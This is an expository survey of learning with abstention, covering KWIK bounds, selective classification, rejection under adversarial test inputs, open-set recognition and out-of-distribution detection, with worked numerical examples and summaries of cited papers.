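These are worst-case figures, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the eluder dimension can be overly pessimistic. A different algorithm does better with the same ReLU units, but it only has to find actions with high rewards and may misjudge many actions along the way. A learner that must never give an inaccurate answer cannot benefit in the same way, because both 0 and 0.9 remain possible whatever algorithm it uses.

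The eluder dimension also appears in limits on how many questions a learner asks an expert. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) analyses a learner that can ask which of two actions is better. Ignoring the number of actions and logarithmic factors, it asks at most about d²/Δ² questions, where d is the eluder dimension and Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the rest. This limit is useful for linear functions, but if d is in the hundreds of millions, it exceeds the number of rounds in any realistic run, and the learner may ask in every round.

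One recent response is to measure only the relevant part of the class. *Eluder dimension* (2026) studies generalized linear models, which pass a linear score through a fixed curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, very different scores give similar outputs, and the ordinary eluder dimension can be large. A localized version gives tighter limits on the total loss from poor choices, and these limits shrink when the best available action has a small loss. This helps an agent that is judged on its average loss, but it does not restore a guarantee for every answer.

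### When the true rule is missing

Without realizability, the surviving rules can agree and still be wrong, as they were about the very thick shelves. Balsubramani remarks that requiring no mistakes makes no sense here, so the definition has to change.

One exception to the true rule can make the learner wrong about many other inputs. Suppose the true threshold is 700, except that shelves of thickness 900 break because of a flaw in the wood. If 900 is the first input, the learner abstains, receives the label "no", and eliminates every threshold up to 900, including 700. The remaining 124 rules all output "no" on thicknesses from 700 to 899, so the learner rejects these 200 sound thicknesses without ever abstaining.

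One remedy is to add every rule that differs from a threshold at a single number, so that the class contains the true rule. But until the shelf learner finds the exception, any number it has not seen might be the exception, so it has to abstain on all of them and can only repeat answers it has memorized.

Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the problem is unavoidable in general. They assume that the true rule differs from some rule in the class on at most l inputs. For some finite classes, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must then make at least l mistakes. For example, suppose the class contains only the rule "always yes" and there are infinitely many inputs. The learner must eventually stop abstaining, and the adversary can save the exceptions until then. For some infinite classes, the minimum rises to l + d, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner that never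 abstains would need to make if the true rule were in the class.

Even the best rule in the class may also be slightly wrong everywhere, as when a linear model describes a machine well but imperfectly. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the framework to allow for these errors. They prove that an efficient learner in the relaxed framework still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

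Related work on choosing actions shows how severe the slowdown can be for linear models. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved that an agent may need exponentially many trials even if a linear model approximates the reward of every action. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) traces the result to a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which only one of a vast number of actions brings a reward.

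Suppose one secret vector among the 485 million has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0. The dot product with the secret vector is 1 for that vector and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the rest, so this linear function is never off by more than 0.1. An adversary can present the vectors one at a time to a KWIK learner whose answers must be within, for example, 0.4 of the truth. Each zero the learner observes gives it almost no information about the next vector, so it has to abstain on nearly all of them. An error of 0.1 in the model raises the number of abstentions from 8,000 to hundreds of millions.

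Van Roy and Dong explain that the problem becomes tractable if the linear approximation is accurate enough. The haystack of vectors can then no longer be large. If the dot product of every two vectors had to be smaller than 1/8,000 in size, at most 8,000 vectors would fit into 8,000 dimensions.

Sparsity can also help when the model is only approximately right. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) considers models in which only s of the d features matter and the approximation error is ε. Its algorithm finds an action whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε of the best after roughly (d/ε)^s trials, which is polynomial when s is fixed. Earlier methods came only within about ε√d of the best. With d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, that bound is about 9, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The number of trials still grows exponentially with s, and the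 algorithm chooses which actions to try, which a KWIK learner cannot do.

A learner can do without realizability altogether if its guarantee covers only its total loss. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, charge up to 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed price c for an abstention. Their learner chooses among K experts, each of which consists of a prediction rule and a rule for when to abstain. An adversary may choose both the inputs and the labels. After T rounds, the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

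√(2(c² + 1)T ln K).

With c = 0.2, 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 380, or 0.038 per round, falling to about 0.004 per round after a million rounds. In this setting, unlike in KWIK, an abstention does not reveal the correct label. Cortes and colleagues have in mind cases such as a voice assistant that asks a user to rephrase a question. However, the guarantee is only as good as the best expert, and individual answers can still be badly wrong.

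MIRI's 2016 talk proposes a condition that would say something about rare disasters. The program has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to every possible rule f. The true rule comes from another prior, P, which the program does not know. The *grain of truth* condition is that for every f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The program may therefore underestimate a rule's probability, but by at most a factor of k. The aim is for it to perform almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start.

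Summing the inequality over all the rules that would make an action disastrous shows that if the probability of disaster is q under Q, it is at most kq under P. With k = 1,000, an action whose risk the program estimates at one in a million has a true risk of at most one in a thousand. The program could act when its estimate is that low and ask a person otherwise. At an estimated risk of one in a thousand, the condition gives no protection, because the upper bound on the true risk is 1.

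This replaces a yes-or-no assumption about the hypothesis class with a quantitative one, but the new assumption can also fail. If Q gives zero probability to a rule that might be true under P, no value of k satisfies the condition. Someone also has to know a suitable k, and a very large one would make the program ask about almost everything. MIRI reported early results suggesting that a program could do well while avoiding catastrophes in at least some settings, such as online supervised learning, but it had not finished the work.

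## Selective classification: buying accuracy with silence

A KWIK learner may have to abstain very often because its guarantee covers the worst possible sequence of inputs. Selective classification usually assumes i.i.d. data instead. The learner trains once on a random sample, then answers or abstains on new cases from the same distribution without receiving more labels.

### Coverage and selective risk

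A selective classifier is a predictor f combined with a selection rule g. The predictor gives a label for every input x, and the system outputs that label if g(x) = 1 and abstains if g(x) = 0. For an input X with correct label Y, the coverage is

Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The selective risk is

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g),

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Dividing by the coverage gives the error rate among answered cases only.

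Often g compares a confidence score with a threshold. Suppose a predictor labels ten cases with confidence 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.52, and is wrong about the cases at 0.92, 0.66 and 0.52.

| Answer if confidence is at least | Cases answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
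| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but it does not always lower the risk. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes three correct answers and keeps a mistake made with high confidence.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe three ways to choose a point on this trade-off. One is to limit abstentions. A clinic whose specialist has time for three of the ten cases would pick a threshold of 0.70. Another is to limit errors. A clinic that tolerates an error rate of at most 5 percent would pick 0.95 and refer seven cases. The third is to assign a loss to each abstention, as Chow did. If an error has a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.3, the average loss per case is 0.19 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.21 at 0.95.

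### Answering only when the surviving rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener were most interested in the extreme case of zero risk. A learner achieves it in the realizable setting with noise-free labels by answering only where all hypotheses in the version space agree, as in the shelf example. They prove that no other strategy with this guarantee can have higher coverage.

The i.i.d. assumption greatly affects how often such a learner abstains. Suppose shelf thickness varies continuously from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the learner sees m labelled examples. It abstains only between the thickest "no" and the thinnest "yes". The chance that a stretch of length t just above the true threshold contains no examples is (1 − t)^m, so the average distance up to the nearest "yes" is about 1/(m + 1). The same holds on the other side, so the whole gap averages about 2/(m + 1) in length. With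 99 examples, the gap averages about 2 percent of the range, so coverage is about 98 percent.

If the learner also received a label after each abstention, it would abstain about 14 times on its first 1,000 random inputs, whereas an adversary who chooses the inputs can force 1,023 abstentions when there are 1,024 thresholds.

For any finite hypothesis class H, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

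1 − (1/m)(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

For 1,024 rules and δ = 0.05, this formula requires about 35,600 examples to guarantee 98 percent coverage, far more than thresholds need. Classes in which each rule accepts exactly one input, as in the permit office example, do require a number of that order of magnitude. A learner that always answers needs only about 500 examples to bring its error rate below 2 percent with 1,024 rules, because its bound contains ln |H| instead of |H|.

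Infinite classes can be even worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with linear classifiers, which separate points with a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat boundary. All the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, like the brackets in ")(", and the true rule is a line between them. However many examples the learner has, a line can cut off the stretch of arc between two neighbouring examples and still classify every example correctly. The lines that fit the examples therefore disagree about every new point, and coverage is zero. If the learner instead picked any one of these lines and always predicted with it, its error rate would fall toward zero as the sample grew.

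Results are better when the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds. Only the outermost examples restrict the version space, and such clouds have few outermost points. For a fixed failure probability, the uncovered share is at most on the order of (log m)^(d²)/m with m examples in d dimensions. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, this bound is about 0.04 for a million examples in two dimensions. In ten dimensions it is about 10^108, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1.

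The *disagreement coefficient*, which Steve Hanneke introduced for active learning, captures the difference between thresholds and the two arcs. Take all the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of inputs. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the share of inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree to r. For thresholds it is 2, because the rules lie within r on either side of the true threshold and so disagree on a stretch of 2r. On the arcs, lines that each misclassify only a tiny stretch can together disagree on every point, so the ratio is about 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks.

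The learner can check whether the classifiers in the version space agree without listing them. It adds each new input to the training set with the label "yes" and tests whether any linear classifier fits all the data, then repeats the test with the label "no". If a classifier fits in both cases, the learner abstains. Both tests are fast for linear classifiers. El-Yaniv and Wiener also used this method to improve an ordinary confidence threshold, by answering whenever all the classifiers in the version space agree, even if the confidence is low.

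### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, even the best rule in the class makes errors, so zero risk is generally out of reach. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore aimed, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), to match the best rule's error rate on the cases the learner answers. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015), Wiener and El-Yaniv showed that the same strategy can, with high probability, give the best rule's answer on every such case.

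The learner keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest training error in the class, and answers only where all of these rules agree. In the 2011 version, "close" means within

4√(2(d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m),

where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold labels a thin shelf "yes" and a thicker one "no".

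With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin for thresholds is about 0.23. Suppose 10 percent of labels are flipped at random and the true threshold is in the middle of the range. Moving the threshold by a distance s then adds 0.8s to its error rate, so the learner keeps thresholds up to about 0.28 away on either side, and coverage is roughly 43 percent. Raising coverage to about 94 percent takes a million examples, whereas 99 examples were enough for 98 percent without noise.

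Matching the best rule in the class is also a weaker guarantee than being correct. Without realizability, even the best rule makes mistakes, and the learner may confidently repeat them, such as the best threshold's wrong answer on very thick shelves.

Finding the rules with the lowest training error is computationally hard, so El-Yaniv and Wiener also devised a practical approximation. They force the model to give a new input the opposite of its predicted label and measure how much the training error rises. If the rise is small, the training data provide little evidence for either label, and the model abstains. They tested this on six medical data sets with support vector machines, a standard method for finding a linear boundary, using 100 training examples at a time. Their method outperformed abstention based on distance from the boundary on five data sets and matched it on the sixth, but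 it was much slower. On the Pima diabetes data, the distance method never brought the error rate below 8 percent at any level of coverage, while the new method reduced it steadily to zero.

### Confidence scores in deep networks

Testing for agreement this way would require retraining a deep network for every new input, and a large network could probably fit either label. Most work on deep networks therefore uses confidence scores. A network that classifies images typically ends with a *softmax* function, which converts its scores for the possible classes into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is the confidence score.

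In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv combined this score with a guarantee. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes their method, which takes a trained network and rejects enough inputs to keep the selective risk below a chosen level with high probability. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that they achieved a top-5 error of 2 percent at 60 percent coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.

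A guarantee on selective risk, the error rate among the cases a network answers, depends on labelled cases that the network did not train on. Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance and the network answers 300 such cases without an error. If the true selective risk were above 1 percent, this would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Choosing among many thresholds requires a correction, because each one adds another chance of a lucky result. The guarantee also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution.

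Geifman and El-Yaniv's later SelectiveNet (2019) trains the predictor and the selection rule together. *COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that the gains from SelectiveNet and a similar method, Deep Gamblers, came mainly from a better-trained classifier rather than the selection mechanism.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a selective classifier with an ideal one that uses the same predictor but answers every case the predictor gets right before any it gets wrong. In the ten-case example, the predictor is right seven times, so the ideal classifier makes no errors at any coverage up to 70 percent. The actual system is 75 percent accurate at 40 percent coverage, 25 percentage points below the ideal.

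They trace this gap to five sources. Some labels cannot be predicted from the input, and some models are too simple to capture the true pattern. The confidence scores may rank cases in the wrong order. A small validation set makes the measurements unreliable, and training problems or a distribution shift can add errors. In their experiments, unpredictable labels and limited models could account for large gaps.

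The ordering problem explains why recalibration helps so little. *Calibration* adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. But if the adjustment lowers all the scores without changing their order, the mistake that scored 0.92 still ranks above the correct answers that scored 0.88, 0.81 and 0.74, and the system still answers the same cases at each level of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot found that improving the order requires more information, such as richer features of the input or the views of several models.

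Song and colleagues show how much ranking cases better can increase coverage. Their classifier assigns 30-second stretches of overnight brain recordings to stages of sleep, with a target error rate of 5 percent among accepted answers. A softmax threshold gave 31.5 percent coverage. They then trained a separate score to predict the classifier's errors from its own outputs and those of a second model, and adjusted this score to accept as many cases as possible. Coverage rose to 50.4 percent with an error rate of 4.5 percent, although the classifier's labels did not change. The data came from only 20 people, and the method has no formal guarantee for new people.

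*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's confidence scores to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. For instance, a lender could make its model report low confidence for certain applicants as a pretext for turning them away. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration audits with a way to verify the model's computations.

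*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels. Suppose a model scores how well the correct label fits each of 99 calibration cases. The system sets a cutoff that 90 of those 99 labels pass, and for a new case it lists every label that passes. If the new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, the probability that the list contains its correct label is at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds for any model, but the 90 percent is an average over cases, and a list may be too long to be useful.

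*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines this method with abstention. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Choosing which cases to answer can break this condition. One of the paper's algorithms preserves it by including the new case when computing the cutoff for answering, so the cutoff has to be recomputed for each new case.

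*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) returns to version spaces by limiting how abruptly a classifier's output may change. An image network turns each picture into a point in space, and a *Lipschitz constraint* caps how fast a class's lead over its rivals can change with distance. Suppose a labelled picture of a cat has a lead of at least 2, and the lead can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. Every classifier that satisfies these conditions must then label all pictures within 0.5 units of that picture "cat". Elsewhere, the system abstains unless other labelled pictures determine the label.

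Khosravani tested this on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, only 50 of which were labelled. When an algorithm chose those 50 to lie near as many other pictures as possible, coverage reached 80 percent, compared with 51 percent for a random choice. The network that placed the pictures in space had already trained on a separate set of images. But on photographs of house numbers, coverage with the same algorithm fell from 78 to 61 percent as the share of labelled pictures rose from 0.5 to 5 percent, because new labels also changed the classifier and its constraints.

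The guarantee covers agreement among the classifiers that satisfy the constraint. If two classes lie close together in the network's space, the correct labels may change faster than the constraint allows, and the classifiers can all agree on a wrong answer. The constraint makes unanimity possible for a deep network, but only by replacing realizability with another assumption.

### When an adversary chooses the test inputs

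Selective risk is an average, so a low value offers little protection against a spammer who can send endless copies of one misjudged image. A classifier that answers only when all hypotheses consistent with the data agree avoids this danger, but for classes like the lines between the two arcs, it never answers.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way between these extremes for a learner that sees all its test inputs, without labels, before it has to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

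1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the hypothesis class for a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

If the true rule is in the class, it is one of the candidates in step 2, because it fits all the training examples. When the search stops, h therefore disagrees with the true rule, and so errs, on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

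On the two arcs, the algorithm accepts inputs in a disputed stretch between examples as long as few test inputs fall there. If an attacker sends thousands of inputs to that stretch, the search finds a line that cuts them off, and the algorithm rejects them.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows h, the training data and the algorithm. With n training examples and n test inputs, errors and wrongful rejections are each at most about

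√((2d/n) log₂ 2n),

plus a small term for the failure probability. For thresholds and n = 10,000, this is about 5.4 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning with i.i.d. data achieves about d/n. Halving the rate therefore takes roughly four times as many examples, both labelled and unlabelled.

An error rate of 5.4 percent on 10,000 test inputs allows 540 errors, so an attacker who needs only one may succeed. Noise weakens the guarantee further. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on 2 percent of cases, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and wrongful rejections will both stay below 5 percent.

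Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of their method on handwritten letters. They simulated an attacker who found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, changing a single pixel imperceptibly in every copy. These copies made up half the test set. SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.02 percent on ordinary letters and a reported 76.78 percent on the attacker's test set. The second figure is too high for a set that was half ordinary letters, so it probably covers only the altered ones. The simple version of their method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected inputs that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable cutoff, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

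Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of i.i.d. inputs into which an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted, but it sees the correct label after every round. Mistakes count on all inputs, while abstentions count only on the i.i.d. ones. In KWIK, by contrast, every abstention counts against the limit.

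Their main algorithm needs to know the distribution of normal inputs, though not their labels. Thresholds on a continuous range show why this helps. Suppose normal thicknesses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the stream has 1,000 rounds. While the undecided gap is longer than 1/1,000, the learner answers with the label that, if correct, would leave more of the gap undecided. Each mistake at least halves the gap, so the learner can make at most ten. Once the gap is shorter than 1/1,000, the learner abstains inside it. Normal inputs land there less than once on average over the whole stream, and abstaining on inserted inputs carries no penalty. A learner that had to answer every time could make a mistake in every round, because an adversary could always pick the middle of the gap.

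For a class of VC dimension d and a stream of T rounds, Goel and colleagues' general algorithm has a total error on the order of d² log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the number of mistakes to the order of d log T, with at most two wrongful abstentions on average. When d is 1 and T is a million, their upper bound is 48 mistakes.

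In practice, the distribution of normal inputs is often unknown, and Goel and colleagues had algorithms for that case only for certain classes, such as those of VC dimension 1. Two papers from February 2026, Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* and Edelman and Goel's *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study how much a learner can achieve without knowing the distribution. Blanchard and colleagues largely settled the question for an adversary who plans all the insertions in advance. A learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^α and wrongful abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1, and for some classes no learner can do better. With a million rounds, d = 1 and α = ½, both numbers are on the order of 1,000, compared with dozens of errors when the learner knows the distribution.

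An adversary who reacts to the learner's answers is harder to handle. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues' mistake bound then gains a term on the order of p⁵ log⁵ T, where T is the number of rounds. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, this term is far larger than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

These results also assume that some rule in the class gives the correct label for every input, including those the adversary inserts. If an animal belongs to none of the categories a system has learned, none of the labels for those categories is correct.

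## Open-set recognition: rejecting what belongs to no known class

Open-set recognition is classification in which some test inputs belong to none of the classes seen in training, and the system should reject them. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that an ordinary classifier assigns the entire feature space to the known classes. The classifier therefore gives every input one of their labels, however little the input resembles the training examples, and rejects none.

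Suppose a classifier separates apples from melons by weight alone. Its score s is 0 at 500 grams and rises by 1 for every further 100 grams, and it calculates the probability of "melon" as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A melon of 1 kilogram has a score of 5 and a probability of 99.3 percent, while a small melon of 520 grams has a probability of only 55 percent. A dog of 20 kilograms has a score of 195, which gives a probability of almost 100 percent. If the classifier abstains whenever its confidence is below 90 percent, it refers the small melon to a person but classifies the dog as a melon.

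Chow's rule and softmax thresholds deal with cases like the small melon, where two known classes are both plausible. The dog is a different problem, because the classifier compares "melon" only with "apple", and "melon" scores much higher. Adding dogs to the training data would help with dogs, but "each negative example is negative in its own way", as the computer vision researchers Zhou and Huang wrote, and there are too many kinds of non-fruit to collect them all.

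### Open space risk and the 1-vs-set machine

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They call the region far from all known examples *open space*, and argue that a learner has no good basis for assigning a label there. Let f(x) be 1 where a classifier accepts an input as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. The *open space risk* is

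R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. It is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any example. The learner then looks for the rule in its hypothesis class that minimizes

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight. A rule that accepted only a tiny spot around each positive training example would do perfectly on both terms and recognize almost nothing new, so the hypothesis class has to exclude such rules.

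Scheirer and colleagues apply this to the linear support vector machine (SVM), which accepts everything on one side of a plane. Suppose all the examples lie within distance 1 of a single point on that plane, and S has radius 10. Open space then makes up 1 − (1/10)^d of the accepted region in d dimensions, or 99 percent in two dimensions.

Their alternative, the *1-vs-set machine*, adds a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the positive examples, and accepts only what lies between the two. It starts with the planes touching the outermost positive examples, then moves them step by step to reduce a penalty. If w is the distance between the planes divided by the spread of the positive examples, the main part of the penalty is w + 1/w. This equals 2 when the planes just enclose the examples, and 2.5 when the gap is twice or half as wide. The penalty also includes the training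 error, and users can add terms for the space next to each plane.

For the fruit classifier, a second boundary at 5 kilograms would exclude the dog, but a 2-kilogram brick would still be classified as a melon. With more features, the slab between the planes extends without limit in every direction parallel to them, so some open space risk remains, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out. Scheirer and colleagues treat the risk as zero in the limit because the slab's share of a ball approaches zero as the ball grows. In two dimensions, for example, a slab 2 units wide fills only about 1.3 percent of a circle of radius 100. But their own ratio divides by the accepted region rather than the whole ball, and by that measure about 99 percent of what the slab accepts is open space.

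The second plane still helped in practice. Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and took the negative test images from another. When training included only three negative classes, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than a linear SVM over a series of tests. In a face verification test with 12 known people, the two methods did about equally well when the test images included no strangers. With up to 82 strangers added, the 1-vs-set machine did significantly better.

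### OpenMax

To bound a region in every direction, later methods defined open space as everything more than a distance r from all training examples, as *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) recounts. These methods also used scores that decrease with distance from the data. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied this idea to deep networks with *OpenMax*, which replaces the softmax layer.

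OpenMax measures distance between *activation vectors*, the lists of raw class scores that a network computes just before softmax. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the score for "hammerhead", but also those for other sharks and whales, and hardly affects "baseball". Each class therefore has a characteristic pattern. The method works as follows:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
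2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for modelling extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve converts any distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, find the ten classes with the highest scores and calculate the outlier probability for each.
4. Remove part of each of these scores. The share to remove is the outlier probability multiplied by 0.9 for the top class, 0.8 for the second, and so on.
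5. Add up the amounts removed and make the total the score of a new class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives an image of rocks a score of 8 for "baseball" and 0 for everything else. Softmax makes it a baseball with 99.7 percent confidence. If its outlier probability for "baseball" is 0.9, OpenMax removes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the score. That leaves 1.52 for "baseball" and gives 6.48 to "unknown", which now has a probability of 98 percent. (The formula that Bendale and Boult print for step 4 would instead penalize images for being close to the average, but their explanation makes the intended direction clear.)

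Bendale and Boult prove that this limits open space risk. Softmax doesn't limit it, because raising the top class's score always raises that class's probability. The limit applies to the space of activation vectors. Very different images can produce similar vectors, so the limit doesn't restrict how strange an image may look.

They tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 images from its 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which other researchers had optimized until a network confidently recognized an object that no person could see. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold. It was good at rejecting fooling images, which had one high class score but not the usual pattern of other scores. Nobody had optimized those images to pass OpenMax's own distance test, so the result is little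 evidence of how well it would reject images that had been.

OpenMax often accepts unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar species of shark. Bendale and Boult also expect it to accept a hammerhead picture subtly altered so that the network classifies it as a great white shark. It did reject one altered to be classified as a scuba diver, because the network responds so differently to sharks and divers.

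### Rejecting whatever looks improbable

Another approach is to train a generative model on the known inputs, so that it learns a probability density over possible images, and then reject any image whose density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed a version of this in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, which can calculate the density of any image exactly. They report results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

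| Training collection | New images from the same collection | Images from a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model gave higher densities to the images it should have rejected. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Any threshold low enough to accept most animals and vehicles would also accept the house numbers. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

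Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to variance. Pixel values in the house-number images have roughly the same averages as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so these images lie closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Reducing any image's contrast raised its density. Their derivation uses an approximation and covers only a restricted form of Glow, but it correctly predicts how several other collections rank by density. It also fits the finding that a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10.

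High-dimensional geometry makes this less paradoxical. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it, so an image at the exact centre would be very unlike a typical sample. Some later methods therefore test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that there are several notions of typicality and that choosing among them can be arbitrary. They also mention that Kirichenko and colleagues blame the layer design of models like Glow.

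Li, Lu and colleagues think the problem affects any model of the known inputs. Whether an input is more likely to be unknown than known depends on the ratio of its density among unknown inputs to its density among known ones, and such a model estimates only the second density. In their example, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs rejects values far from 0 on either side. Given a random known input and a random unknown one, it assigns the known one the higher density about 86 percent of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of 0, assigns higher density to values further to the left and gets about 92 percent right. It does better because the unknown inputs happen to lie on the right, which could not be learned from the training data.

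### Whether rejection can be learned at all

Learning theorists have studied in general terms whether a learner that has seen only known inputs can find a rule that separates them from unknown ones. Fang and colleagues introduced a theory of this problem in 2022. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that finding such a rule is impossible in several settings and identifies practical settings in which it is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the theory and disprove one of its conjectures.

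Even when known and unknown inputs never overlap, a learner may be unable to distinguish them. Suppose all the examples are numbers between 0 and 1. The known inputs might be every number in that range, or a trillion isolated points with unknown inputs filling the gaps. A learner that has seen a thousand examples can't tell which is true, but it should accept numbers in the gaps in the first case and reject them in the second. More examples don't help, because the number of isolated points could always be far larger.

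Garov and Chaudhuri therefore look for further assumptions that make learning possible. Under their weaker guarantee, the learner keeps drawing examples until its own stopping condition is met. Their stronger guarantee sets in advance a number of examples that is enough for every case the assumptions allow.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learner decides when to stop | Number set in advance |
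|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap wider than τ between known and unknown inputs | Possible | Possible if the known region has a limited size |
| A smoothly varying density for the known or the unknown inputs | Possible | Possible if the known region has a limited size |
| A convex known region, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| A convex known region whose inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible |

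Their basic procedure resembles the learner that answers only when all surviving rules agree. It considers every arrangement of known and unknown inputs that is consistent with the examples, and rejects a new input if it is unknown in any of them. If there is a guaranteed gap of τ between known and unknown inputs, this means accepting everything within τ of some example and rejecting the rest. As long as the assumption holds, the procedure never accepts an unknown input, even one that an adversary has chosen.

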